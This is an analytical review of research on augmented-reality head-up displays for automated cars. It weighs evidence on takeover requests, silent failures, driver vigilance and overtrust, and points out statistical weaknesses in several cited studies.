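A driver looking straight ahead can read a label on the windshield and miss a cyclist a few degrees away. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. *Visionary Co-Driver* (2025), which proposes pointing out risks on a head-up display, cites a 2023 paper on the problem in which W. Chen, J. Song and colleagues studied how an unexpected hazard's position relative to a displayed graphic affects whether drivers see it. If position matters, keeping drivers' eyes forward is not enough to ensure that they notice hazards.

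The human-factors researchers Hyungil Kim and Joseph Gabbard are the other main source for this worry. Vezzani and colleagues repeatedly cite Kim and Gabbard's *Assessing Distraction Potential of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays for Vehicle Drivers* (2022) when they warn that clutter and ambiguous graphics can hide important information and add to the driver's mental load. Kim and Gabbard also ran the experiment in which a virtual shadow worked much better than a box around the pedestrian, so they seem to object more to badly chosen graphics than to augmented reality itself.

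The distraction argument is stronger for a supervising driver than for someone driving by hand. Consider only the hazards that the driver has to catch, and let $m$ be the share of them that the display marks. Suppose that a mark raises the driver's chance of noticing a hazard by $g$, and that the marks elsewhere lower the chance of noticing an unmarked one by $c$. The overlay helps on balance only if

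$$mg > (1-m)c.$$

If $g$ is 20 percentage points and $c$ is 5, a display that marks 90 percent of hazards raises the driver's chance of noticing a hazard by 17.5 points on average. That would help someone driving by hand, who has to catch every hazard. A supervising driver mainly has to catch the hazards that the car mishandles, many of which the car will have failed to detect. If the display marks only 10 percent of the mishandled hazards, it lowers the driver's chance of noticing one by 2.5 points on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same display could help a person who is driving and hinder a person who is supervising.

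Graphics may also make the car seem more competent than it is. After seeing frames around a thousand pedestrians, a driver has fairly good reason to assume that no frame means no pedestrian. That assumption is almost always right, but it fails when the car misses a pedestrian, which is the kind of case the car needs a supervisor for. Some advocates of augmented reality take this risk seriously. Riegler, Riener and Holzmann (2021), in *Augmented Reality for Future Mobility*, hope that explanations on the windshield will increase trust in automated cars, but they also call for research on overtrust.

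### The vigilance view

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Watching is hard because so little happens. According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on such a source of information for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. It is also odd to have the operator check the automatic control, since the plant installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

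Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice and the operator has lost track of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what it is doing. An operator who has to act at once can draw on only a minimum of information, and a driver may have only a few seconds to take over.

Bainbridge also considered whether better displays would solve the problem. One proposal was a screen showing the acceptable range for each measurement, so that operators could see when a measurement fell outside it. She argued that operators will not watch the screen if the control system rarely fails, and that a computer that could calculate the acceptable ranges could do the checking itself.

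Her reply about checking is weaker for cars, because a driver sees the road independently of the car's sensors and can notice that a planned path runs through a pedestrian when the software cannot. But her point about watching applies well to cars. The driver has to be comparing the path with the road at the moment the path is wrong, perhaps after months in which it was right. The half-hour limit is more plausible for an empty motorway than for city traffic, where the scene keeps changing.

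Norman shares much of this view. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a keynote talk on automated vehicles, he compared drivers with airline pilots. Pilots usually have minutes to respond when an autopilot fails at cruising altitude, and many train in a simulator every six months. Drivers have one or two seconds and seldom train again after passing their test. Norman concluded that carmakers should "aim for collaboration, not supervision". The driver would keep deciding where to turn and how fast to go, while the car handled the exact steering and braking. He saw full automation, which frees the driver from supervising, as the eventual solution.

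Bainbridge's remedies are somewhat different. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For a car, a milder version would restrict the system to roads where it can handle sudden failures by itself, as UNECE's Level 3 rule is meant to do. She also mentioned a 1981 proposal to have a computer check operators' eye movements, an early form of driver monitoring. But she warned that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a camera may confirm that a driver's eyes are on the road while the driver is thinking about something else.

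### What is common ground and what is in dispute

None of these researchers wants a windshield full of graphics. Wang and colleagues warn that more information is not always better, and Norman warns that too many signals are worse than too few. Norman still wants the car to warn the driver as it nears its limits, for example by vibrating the steering wheel or seat. Bainbridge agrees that anyone who must notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help. Vezzani and colleagues accept that graphics alone will not get the attention of a driver absorbed in something else. All of them could probably accept a takeover request that combines a sound with one well-placed mark on the road.

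The three views disagree least about using augmented reality to help drivers after a takeover request. The driver already knows that something is wrong, and a mark on the obstacle saves them from searching for it. But the mark might also hold their gaze, so that they miss a van in the next lane.

Help without a request is much more contentious, partly because people disagree about the sign of $c$ in the inequality above. If an unframed pedestrian stands out among framed ones, $c$ is negative, and the overlay helps even with people the car missed. If drivers mostly look where the frames are, $c$ is positive. Wang and colleagues' simulator study of silent failures bears directly on this question.

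A related dispute is about how overlays affect drivers' attention when the car is working properly. Drivers may notice fewer unmarked objects with an overlay than without one, and it is unclear whether a better design would solve this problem.

In Wang and colleagues' study, displays that included the planned path increased drivers' trust, although the car failed six times for each driver. Those who want drivers to accept automation can see this as a success, while those who want drivers to supervise it can see a hazard. Earlier findings on trust are also mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites one study in which coloured segmentation improved situation awareness without changing trust, and another in which a symbol for the car's uncertainty increased both. The useful test is whether drivers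 trust the car less in situations where it is unreliable.

Bainbridge could accept all of this and still deny that the main problem is a lack of information. The strongest evidence against her would be a display that still helps drivers after an hour of faultless driving by the car. If the benefit fades as drivers stop looking, a lack of information was not the main problem. Most studies cannot be used to test this because, as Vezzani and colleagues note, researchers have tried most prototypes only in short drives.

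### Why virtual reality raises a separate question

The case for overlays depends on the driver being able to compare what the car detects with the street itself. A virtual reality headset blocks the direct view of the street, so the driver can no longer make that comparison. If software builds the virtual scene from the car's detections, a pedestrian the car has missed will not appear in it, and the driver cannot notice the mistake by looking more closely.

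A camera feed can restore some of the driver's ability to check what the car perceives. In *Seeing What the Vehicle Sees*, Islam, Shafin and Kabir (2026) connected a robot car to a virtual reality headset. The wearer sits in a virtual cabin that moves through a virtual copy of the robot's track. A screen on the dashboard shows live video from the robot's camera, so the wearer might spot something the robot has overlooked. But the video is only 640 by 480 pixels and refreshes ten times a second, and a real car at 50 km/h would travel 1.4 metres between frames.

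Over 20 runs, the headset displayed all the robot's monitored decisions correctly. This shows that the link transmitted the decisions accurately, but not whether the decisions themselves were right. Islam and colleagues designed the system for passengers and have not yet tested whether it improves awareness or trust.

A headset also has to improve on something different in each job. In the driving seat, it replaces the view through a windshield, which works without power or software. A remote supervisor has no direct view of the road, so the alternative is an ordinary monitor. In training, the alternative may be no practice with rare failures. Bainbridge thought that people could learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic simulator, but she added that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

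## Whether augmented reality improves takeovers that the car requests

Augmented reality is probably most likely to help drivers when the car requests a takeover. In simulators, graphics that appear fixed to the road have mostly led drivers to steer and brake more smoothly after a request. Evidence that drivers also respond sooner is mixed, and there is little evidence that they understand the traffic better.

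### What counts as a better takeover

The most common measure is response time, the interval between the request and the driver's first action. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a gain of half a second is worth

$$d = v\,\Delta t = 27.8 \times 0.5 \approx 14 \text{ metres}.$$

Suppose one driver brakes at 8 m/s² and stops just short of a broken-down car. A second driver who brakes equally hard, but half a second later, hits the car at about 54 km/h.

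Response times from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers count different actions as the response. In some experiments, the driver has to turn the wheel or press the brake past a threshold. In others, the driver only has to press a button on the steering wheel or the space bar of a computer. Pressing a button shows that the driver noticed the request, but not that they knew what to do.

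Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{g}{v - v_{\text{ahead}}}.$$

A driver travelling at 100 km/h, 60 metres behind a stationary car, has a time to collision of 2.2 seconds. If the car ahead is moving at 70 km/h, the time is 7.2 seconds at the same distance. A longer time to collision means a wider safety margin, but it is partly the same result as a shorter response time, because a driver who brakes sooner normally keeps a larger gap.

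Other measures describe how well the driver handles the car. One is the greatest combined acceleration during the takeover,

$$a_{\max} = \max\sqrt{a_{\text{long}}^2 + a_{\text{lat}}^2},$$

where $a_{\text{long}}$ comes from braking or speeding up and $a_{\text{lat}}$ from steering. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² while swerving at 3 m/s² reaches 5 m/s². Lower values usually mean a calmer takeover, although hard braking is sometimes the right response. Another measure is the correlation between the car's sideways position and that of an ideal path around the obstacle. This can mislead, because a car that swerves at the right moments but only half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation, and might hit the obstacle.

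Researchers measure situation awareness by pausing the simulation to question drivers or by asking them to rate their own awareness. Some also infer it from where drivers look or how well they drive, which is much less direct.

### Augmented reality against other displays

The choice of comparison display affects what an experiment can show. Switching from a dashboard screen to augmented reality both moves the message closer to the driver's line of sight and lines up the graphics with the road, so two things change at once. Comparing augmented reality with an ordinary head-up display comes closer to isolating the effect of the alignment.

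Langlois and Soualmi (2016), in *Augmented reality versus classical HUD to take over from automated driving*, compared augmented reality with a classical head-up display, using 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers had ten seconds to take over. They then had to change lanes to follow the navigation system, but traffic was slowing in the lane they needed. The researchers also recorded how drivers handled the situation when driving manually.

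For up to 30 seconds after a takeover, people drove differently than in manual mode. They braked more abruptly, which caused stronger accelerations. Augmented reality reduced both effects. It also helped drivers plan the lane change, so they made it farther ahead of the last possible point. This is fairly good evidence that attaching graphics to the road helps, but the test was easy because drivers had ten seconds' notice and were changing lanes only for navigation.

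In *Exploring the Use of Augmented Reality Interfaces for Driver Assistance* (2019), drivers in a mixed-reality simulator faced three city scenarios in which the car unexpectedly asked them to take over at short notice. The researchers compared graphics attached to the scene on a simulated windshield display with a conventional head-down display. When drivers had to steer immediately after taking over, augmented reality improved their steering and reduced their workload. When they only had to brake or accelerate quickly, they reacted more slowly with augmented reality. They still rated it as more comfortable and helpful in most respects, so a driver's preference is a poor guide to whether a display saves time.

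Researchers at Virginia Tech tested new head-up display designs for highway takeovers. One of them was Hyungil Kim, whose work on distraction makes up much of the case against cluttered windshields. According to *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*, a summary from Safe-D, the US research centre that sponsored the project, drivers responded sooner and had a longer time to collision with the head-up displays, but their ratings of their own situation awareness did not change significantly.

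The most recent of these experiments used a more selective display. In *Ozone*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which parts of a scene a driver is attending to, and compared its predictions with where the risks actually were. The display then drew red three-dimensional frames only around the hazards the driver seemed to have overlooked, which partly addresses the worry about clutter.

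Ten drivers went through ten emergency takeovers, such as sudden braking by the car ahead or another car cutting in. Compared with no display, the frames reduced variation in the car's heading by 22 percent and in its speed by 6.5 percent. The share of successful takeovers rose by about 8 percent, which is at most eight more successes per hundred attempts.

The experiment compared the frames only with no display, so it does not show that they had to line up with the hazards to be useful. A plain warning such as "car from the left" might have helped as much. Zheng and colleagues also do not report the order in which drivers met the two conditions. If a driver faced the same emergency twice, the second attempt would have been easier with or without the frames.

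### When an ordinary head-up display is enough

Two experiments with ordinary head-up displays tested how much a driver might gain just from having the message in a better place, and their results differed.

In *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers' takeover performance* (Shi, Chai and colleagues, 2024), 30 students played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 90 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway. Seven seconds before the car would reach a broken-down vehicle, two beeps and a visual signal prompted the student to take over. The visual signal appeared on the instrument panel, on a head-up display or as coloured light from strips around the edge of the driver's view. Each student took over 12 times, four times with each display.

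| Display | Average takeover time | Share of gaze on the signal | Share of gaze on the broken-down vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument panel | 2.69 s | 4.8% | 21.7% |
| Head-up display | 2.67 s | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Light strips | 2.45 s | 0.4% | 20.1% |

The head-up display's advantage over the instrument panel was 0.02 seconds, or half a metre at 90 km/h, and was not statistically significant. Drivers also looked at the broken-down vehicle less with the head-up display than with either alternative. The difference from the instrument panel comes to about a third of a second over the seven seconds of recorded gaze. Shi and colleagues suggest that the head-up display may have captured drivers' attention.

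The light strips saved 0.22 seconds, or 5.5 metres, compared with the head-up display, probably because drivers could see the colours without looking directly at them. The strips didn't show the road or line up with anything outside. Shi and colleagues did not test augmented reality, so the strips might not have beaten it, but a designer should have to show that an expensive windshield display works better than light strips.

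In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit. They had 29 people type city names or search for a letter on a tablet while a simulated car drove. Seven seconds before a collision, a warning appeared either in the middle of the simulated road scene or on a second tablet, 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. Participants responded by pressing a button on the wheel.

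Drivers missed 3 requests on the head-up display and 15 on the tablet. The reported averages imply 116 requests on each, so the miss rates were about 3 percent and 13 percent. When drivers did notice a request, they were only 0.19 seconds faster with the head-up display. The benefit therefore came mostly from drivers missing fewer requests.

Sound probably explains much of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues' drivers heard two beeps with every request, so they knew to take over even if they didn't see the signal. Gomaa and colleagues mention a sound only in a companion experiment on time budgets. If the warning in the display experiment was silent, that would explain why people absorbed in one tablet often missed a message on another. Cars on the road normally use sound, so the smaller benefit that Shi and colleagues found is the more realistic estimate of how much position alone helps.

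The benefit also seems to have gone mainly to people more absorbed in the other task. Gomaa and colleagues divided participants into two groups by their eye movements. The group that looked longer at the tablet task missed 14 of the 18 requests, including 12 on the head-down tablet. In the other group, response times on the two displays were nearly identical. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, and the groups overlapped considerably, so this finding is tentative.

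Gomaa and colleagues found a clear advantage for the head-up display only in "low-complexity" environments. This was their term for city streets, which had lower speeds than the country roads, even though they also had more buildings and signs. The head-up display saved about 0.75 seconds there if each missed request is counted as seven seconds.

The result for the faster roads is too inconsistent to use. In the text, the researchers describe slightly slower responses with the head-up display, and their analysis shows a difference of 0.42 seconds. The p-value of 0.04 would make this significant, but the confidence interval includes zero. A gain of 0.75 seconds in the city and a loss of 0.42 seconds on the faster roads would average to a gain of less than 0.2 seconds, but the researchers report an overall gain of 0.62 seconds. In the abstract, they recommend head-down displays for hazardous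 events in low-complexity environments, even though their own results under those conditions were better with the head-up display.

### Why graphics help more with steering than with braking

A driver who has to brake needs to know only that braking is necessary. A sound can convey this, while anything on the windshield gives the driver something to look at first. Steering around an obstacle also requires knowing which way to go, how far and by when, and a graphic on the road can show all of this in the right place. This would explain why augmented reality helped the city drivers to steer but slowed them down when they only had to brake or accelerate.

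The other results fit this explanation reasonably well. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the frames steadied the car's heading more than its speed, although percentage changes in two different quantities are not strictly comparable. Langlois and Soualmi found gentler braking, but their drivers had ten seconds and were slowing for traffic as part of a lane change. A graphic may still delay drivers who have to brake at once, even if it helps those with more time prepare to brake gently.

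The kind of graphic probably matters too. *AR DriveSim* (Gabbard, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Lorenz and others (2014) in which graphics on the road marked either a safe path in green or a dangerous one in red. A driver can simply follow the green path, but a driver who sees the red one knows only what to avoid and must still choose between braking and changing lanes.

A green path could lead the driver into a motorcycle that the car has overlooked in the next lane. With a red patch on the blocked lane, the driver still has to decide whether the next lane is free, so they have a reason to check. This advantage would disappear if drivers learned to treat every lane without red as safe.

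Shi and colleagues combined the two colours in a simple symbol, adapted from earlier work by Eriksson and others. A green line beside a picture of a steering wheel meant that the lane on that side was free, a red line meant that it was not, and two red lines meant that the driver had to brake. Compared with a plain request to take over, this symbol lowered the greatest combined acceleration from 5.7 to 4.5 m/s². So a display can help drivers choose a manoeuvre without anchoring graphics to the road. Augmented reality could also show exactly where to steer, which matters more in a narrow gap between roadworks than on a wide, straight motorway.

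The order in which information appears may also matter. Chen and colleagues showed 21 people a takeover message both in stages and all at once. People first looked at the staged message after 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for the other version. They looked at it about three times instead of six or seven, and rated it easier to use.

Animation did not help consistently. Each look at the message lasted longer on average when its icons pulsed and its text changed colour, but people did not find it any sooner. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may have looked at the staged message fewer times partly because it contained less to look at. A quick glance at a message also does not mean a quick glance at the hazard. The experiment can help a designer choose between versions of an augmented reality display, but it did not compare them with any other type of display, so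 it cannot show whether augmented reality was worth having.

Graphics that recommend a manoeuvre have a more basic problem. To draw a safe path around an obstacle, the car must first find the obstacle, judge the gap and check the next lane. A car that can do all this reliably could often drive the path itself. Bainbridge made a similar point about computers that calculate acceptable ranges for an operator to watch.

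A car that requests a takeover may still be able to show the driver a safe path. It might not be allowed to follow that path because it would have to cross a solid line, or it might be nearing the end of the type of road on which it may drive itself. But if it requests the takeover because its cameras are dazzled, it may have no reliable path to show. The most helpful graphics are therefore likely to be missing when the driver has the most to work out.

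### Acting sooner without knowing more

The Virginia Tech drivers responded sooner but did not rate their situation awareness any higher. The ratings may have missed an improvement, and a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the effect was zero. But a display could also speed up drivers' responses without improving their knowledge of the traffic, by showing them what to do so they don't need to find out why.

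Shi and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen. Traffic in the lanes on either side was approaching from behind at 130 km/h, and its distance determined whether a lane change was safe. The nearer group of vehicles started 50 metres back. If the driver began to steer after 2.5 seconds, the first vehicle in that group would be 22 metres behind and closing at 11 metres per second.

Half the drivers received the plain request and had to work out which lane was free. The others saw the red and green lines. Drivers with the lines took over slightly sooner, after 2.46 seconds instead of 2.75, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But they spent about half as much time looking in the mirrors, about 0.46 seconds of the first seven, compared with 0.87 seconds for the other group.

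Trusting the display isn't necessarily bad. A passenger who says "the left lane is clear" saves the driver some checking, and the lines in this experiment were always right. But a test in which the display is never wrong rewards drivers for trusting it, and they gain nothing by checking the mirror as well. On a real road, they might see a motorcycle that the car failed to detect.

Drivers may neglect their mirrors after a takeover even without such help. In Gomaa and colleagues' companion experiment, 37 people took over with 4, 8 or 12 seconds' warning and then drove for up to a minute with no hazard to avoid. They directed about 4 percent of their glances at the mirrors, compared with 7 to 8 percent when they drove manually throughout. Longer warnings did not significantly change how much they used the mirrors. These results are tentative, because a separate analysis of the three mirrors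 found no significant difference between the two kinds of driving.

*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) provides the best direct evidence that augmented reality improves awareness. The researchers added three kinds of graphics to eight-second clips from dashboard cameras. The simplest showed lane lines and the driver's own car, much as some current head-up displays do. The second was a moving model of the surrounding traffic, and the third placed markings directly on the road and vehicles. When a participant reacted to a hazard, the researchers stopped the clip and asked, for example, where the danger came from and which vehicle was nearest.

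Averaged over all the clips, participants answered 86 percent of the questions correctly with augmented reality, 67 percent with the simplest display and 46 percent with the traffic model. Participants did worse with the traffic model than with the simplest display even though the model contained more information. They had to match the small vehicles in the model to the real ones in the scene, which may have taken much of the little time they had.

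The experiment is weak evidence about takeovers. It had only 18 participants, and only six saw each display with any given hazard. Participants clicked a mouse or pressed the space bar when they thought they should take over, rather than steering or braking. The researchers measured the delay from the first visible sign of danger, not from a request by the car. Some of the questions were about the vehicles that the augmented reality display had marked, which probably favoured that display.

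Response times averaged 0.75 seconds with augmented reality, 0.81 with the simplest display and 1.28 with the traffic model. The abstract calls the difference between augmented reality and the traffic model significant but gives a p-value of 0.09, above the researchers' own threshold of 0.05. Participants' answers showed that they knew considerably more with augmented reality than with the simplest display, but they responded at almost the same speed. The Virginia Tech drivers showed the opposite pattern, so response speed is a poor measure of awareness.

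Langlois and Soualmi found that people drove better with augmented reality. They suggested that it had improved awareness, but said that they needed to analyse eye movements to confirm this. They were right to be cautious, because a driver may steer well only because a graphic shows where to go. This may not matter in a requested takeover as long as the graphic is right, but a driver who cannot tell when it is wrong is not supervising the system.

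### How far the results apply to real roads

None of these experiments took place on a road or a test track, and the participants were mostly young. The students in Shi and colleagues' experiment were 19 to 23 years old and had driven for an average of about a year and a half. The average age in Gomaa and colleagues' display experiment was 27, and Chen and colleagues' participants were all between 20 and 30. Older drivers might benefit more from a head-up display, because their eyes refocus less easily between the dashboard and the road, but they might find moving graphics harder to ignore.

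The samples are small for the differences researchers are looking for. Gomaa and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zhang and others of 129 studies of takeover timing, which were not specifically about augmented reality. It found that timing varied considerably with the driver, the surroundings and the activity the request interrupted. With so much variation, an experiment with 10 or 20 people can easily miss a real gain of a tenth of a second, or show one that isn't there.

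Participants also expected the takeover requests. Shi and colleagues explained every symbol until the students fully understood it, gave them two practice takeovers and then asked for 12 more in a session of about 70 minutes. The owner of a Level 3 car might go for months without an urgent request and then have to remember what a red line means, so the measured response times are probably shorter than they would be in real driving. The effect on the comparison between displays is less clear, because surprise might make a well-placed mark more useful, or it might make an unfamiliar graphic one more thing for the driver to work out.

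Simulated graphics also fit the scene better than real ones. Gabbard and colleagues note that most researchers draw augmented reality graphics directly into the simulated road scene. The software that draws the road can then place every graphic exactly where it belongs. Both appear on the same screen, so drivers never have to refocus between them, whereas they may have to with a real head-up display.

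Small vibrations from the road, tyres and suspension make the graphics hard to keep in place. People notice even slight movement between a graphic and the object it marks, and Gabbard and colleagues warn that this movement can distract or confuse them. If a green path is one degree off to the side, it is 1.75 metres out of place at 100 metres, which is half the width of a lane. Drivers might recognise the error if they have several seconds to spare, but they might follow the path if they have to swerve immediately.

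Gabbard and colleagues compared two navigation displays in a driving simulator that used a real head-up display instead of drawing the graphics into the scene. They concluded that graphics attached to the road may not be inherently better than other head-up graphics. Their drivers were following a route rather than taking over, so this does not contradict Langlois and Soualmi, but it is a reason not to assume that aligning graphics with the road always helps.

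Some results should carry over to the road better than others. A simulator that stays still, like the seat, game steering wheel and monitor that Shi and colleagues used, cannot let drivers feel how hard they are braking, so the exact accelerations are among the least trustworthy figures. A ranking of displays can still hold, but only if each display works about as well in a car as in the simulator. That assumption is reasonable for a beep or a coloured light but much less safe for a graphic that has to stay attached to a moving vehicle 50 metres away.

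Some tests in real cars are possible, despite two fair arguments for simulators. The usual argument is that researchers cannot ethically put an unprepared driver in front of a broken-down car at 100 km/h, and Gabbard and colleagues add that simulators are essential until engineers can keep graphics locked to the road. On a closed track, however, researchers can use soft targets that do little damage if a driver hits them. Gabbard and colleagues also describe a study by Wiesner and others in which people drove on real roads with a prototype head-up display that showed navigation graphics for junctions and motorway exits. Drivers kept their eyes towards the road for longer than they did with a head-down display, although the graphics were not attached to the scene and nobody had to take over from automation.

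Many takeover requests are not dangerous, so researchers could test them on real roads. The car could ask the driver to change lanes before a motorway exit, much as in Langlois and Soualmi's simulator, while an instructor sat beside the driver with a second set of pedals. The researchers could then see whether drivers still braked more gently when the sun was low and the graphics were shaking.

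## Whether overlays help when the car fails without warning

A car that requests a takeover has detected a problem, but a car that fails silently keeps driving and drawing its graphics as usual. This is a serious problem for perception overlays because the software that missed a pedestrian also places the frames, so the overlay can't give the driver an independent check of the road.

A driver watching the road can easily spot some of the car's mistakes, such as a planned path that bends out of the lane, or a frame around an empty patch of road where the car has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. But when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, nothing odd appears on the windshield, and the driver has to notice that a frame is missing.

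Showing the car's planned path helps only partly when the car has missed a pedestrian. The path runs straight down the lane, as it would on an empty road, so it doesn't help the driver find the person. But a driver who has already seen the pedestrian can tell from the path that the car isn't going to stop. Without it, the driver has to wait and see whether the car brakes. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², so it would start braking 32 metres before the pedestrian. If the driver takes one second to realise that it hasn't started and to press the pedal, 18 metres remain, and the driver has to brake at 5.3 m/s². A driver who saw from the path at 60 metres that the car wasn't going to stop, and also took a second to respond, would need only 2.1 m/s².

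This works only if the ribbon ends at the car's planned stopping point. A ribbon that shows only direction would run through the pedestrian whether or not the car was about to brake.

### Noticing a missing mark

People are slower to find something that lacks a feature than something that has one. In a 1985 study by the psychologists Anne Treisman and Janet Souther, people found a circle with a line through it almost at once, however many plain circles surrounded it. When they searched for a plain circle among circles with lines, the search took longer with each circle added. An unframed pedestrian among framed ones is like the plain circle, although the comparison is imperfect because someone stepping off a kerb also attracts attention by moving.

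Missing frames are even harder to notice when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in simulated X-ray pictures of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did, because they had learned to give up sooner. They were searching on purpose, whereas a driver may not be checking for missing frames at all.

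How rare would a missing frame be? Suppose the car frames 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians and the driver passes 50 a day. The driver then passes an unframed pedestrian on average once every

$$\frac{1}{50 \times 0.001} = 20 \text{ days}.$$

Most of these pedestrians will be on the pavement, where the car doesn't need to react to them. If the car needs to brake for only one pedestrian in 200, and misses those pedestrians as often as the others, a missing frame will matter once in 4,000 days, or 11 years. In the meantime, the driver will pass about 199 unframed pedestrians without harm, which is good reason to conclude that a missing frame means nothing. Across a million such cars, however, the car would fail to frame a pedestrian it needs to brake for 250 times a day.

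Deliberately leaving some road users unmarked doesn't reproduce this problem, because drivers can learn which types the overlay marks. In the Level 2 simulator study *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022), the overlay drew boxes around one type of road user, blue for vehicles or red for pedestrians. A driver who knows that an overlay marks only vehicles can look for pedestrians unaided, but a driver who has learned to rely on an overlay to mark pedestrians gets no warning when it misses one.

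### An experiment with six silent failures

Wang and colleagues tested 48 drivers in a simulator that moved with the simulated car. Each driver's display showed frames around detected objects, the planned path, both, or neither. Half the drivers drove by day and half at night, so only six people had each combination of display and lighting.

The simulated Level 2 car drove a loop through a town and failed six times without warning. In three failures, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, for example a pedestrian behind an advertising board. During a failure, the display omitted the frame that should have marked the hazard, showed a path running into the hazard, or did both. Drivers could not notice that a frame was missing from a hidden hazard until the hazard came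 into view, because until then there was nothing to frame.

The researchers counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10 percent of its travel. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event as if the driver had avoided the hazard, so a "successful" takeover shows only that the driver began to act in time. On average, drivers acted with 1.1 seconds to spare. To stop in time from 50 km/h, a driver has to start braking 0.9 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle if braking at 8 m/s², or 1.4 seconds before if braking at 5 m/s². Some of the successes could therefore have ended in a crash.

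Drivers who saw frames rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale with a maximum of 7 and an average rating of 5.2. Showing the planned path increased trust by 15.5 points, and showing the path and frames together increased it by 20.8, where trust scores ranged from 0 to 91. But the type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over (p = 0.2).

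Being able to see the hazard mattered far more. The odds that a driver took over were about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it, and about 15 times higher by day than at night.

Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of the displays, but they calculated that they had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized one. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm, so it doesn't settle whether an unframed pedestrian stands out among framed ones or escapes notice because the driver is looking at the frames.

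It is also unclear how many failures the researchers analysed. Forty-eight drivers with six failures each make 288, but the summary of the data lists only 218, made up of 186 takeovers and 32 misses. The statistical tests have up to 239 degrees of freedom, which requires more than 218 observations and would fit all 288. The 70 failures missing from the summary are almost a quarter of the total and could change the success rate, which the summary puts at about 85 percent. It would be 65 percent if all 70 were misses and 89 percent if all were takeovers.

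The paper also contradicts itself about awareness at night. In the results, drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night than by day, but in the discussion and conclusion, Wang and colleagues say it was higher and describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers compensate for the dark by paying more attention. The results are more believable, since drivers at night also took over less often and about 0.6 seconds later. Muscle sensors did show signs of preparation more often at night, but tensing up doesn't necessarily mean that a driver has seen the pedestrian. Designers shouldn't assume that drivers make up for the dark by being more alert.

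### Whether awareness explains the takeovers

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped by improving awareness. They base this on a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a display into two parts:

$$\text{total effect} = ab + c'.$$

$a$ is the change in rated awareness associated with the display, and $b$ is the change in takeovers associated with one more point of awareness. Their product is the indirect effect, which is the part of the display's effect on takeovers that occurs through awareness. The rest is the direct effect, $c'$. For the frames, $a$ was 0.840 and $b$ was 0.512, which gives an indirect effect of 0.43. Adding the direct effects that Wang and colleagues report gives the totals in the last column.

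| Display, compared with none | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects was. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the displays increased takeovers mainly through awareness. But a driver's safety depends on the total effect, which is practically zero for the planned path. The total effect for the frames would be large enough to matter if it were real, since on this scale it is roughly the difference between 80 and 90 percent success. But it is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the direct effect alone runs from −0.68 to 0.70.

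The evidence that displays affected awareness ratings is also stronger than the evidence that awareness affected takeovers. The researchers chose which display each driver used, so the displays probably did cause the differences in ratings. They did not assign levels of awareness, and drivers who rated their awareness highly may have been more skilful or more alert. Drivers also gave their ratings after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over, and those who had just reacted in time had a reason to feel well informed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The analysis is compatible with awareness causing takeovers, but it would look much the same if successful takeovers raised the ratings.

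The mediation analysis itself also has problems. It finds that all three displays raised awareness, whereas the separate regression finds a significant gain over no display only for the frames. The paper itself concludes that displays with a planned path were effective only in increasing trust. If the path didn't raise awareness, it can't have worked through awareness. The regression also finds that the link between awareness and takeovers differed between displays (p = 0.03), but the mediation analysis uses the same value of $b$ for all of them.

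A larger experiment did not find even the link between frames and awareness. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) showed 114 people videos from an automated car that had stopped and needed help from a remote assistant. Some saw pedestrians and vehicles with boxes around them, some saw them coloured in, some saw both, and some saw plain video. Participants rated their awareness with SART, as Wang and colleagues' drivers did, and the ratings did not differ significantly in any of the seven scenes. These people were not supervising a moving car, and the detections they saw were always correct, so the experiment did not test the effect of missing boxes. But it is a reason not to assume that boxes make people feel better informed.

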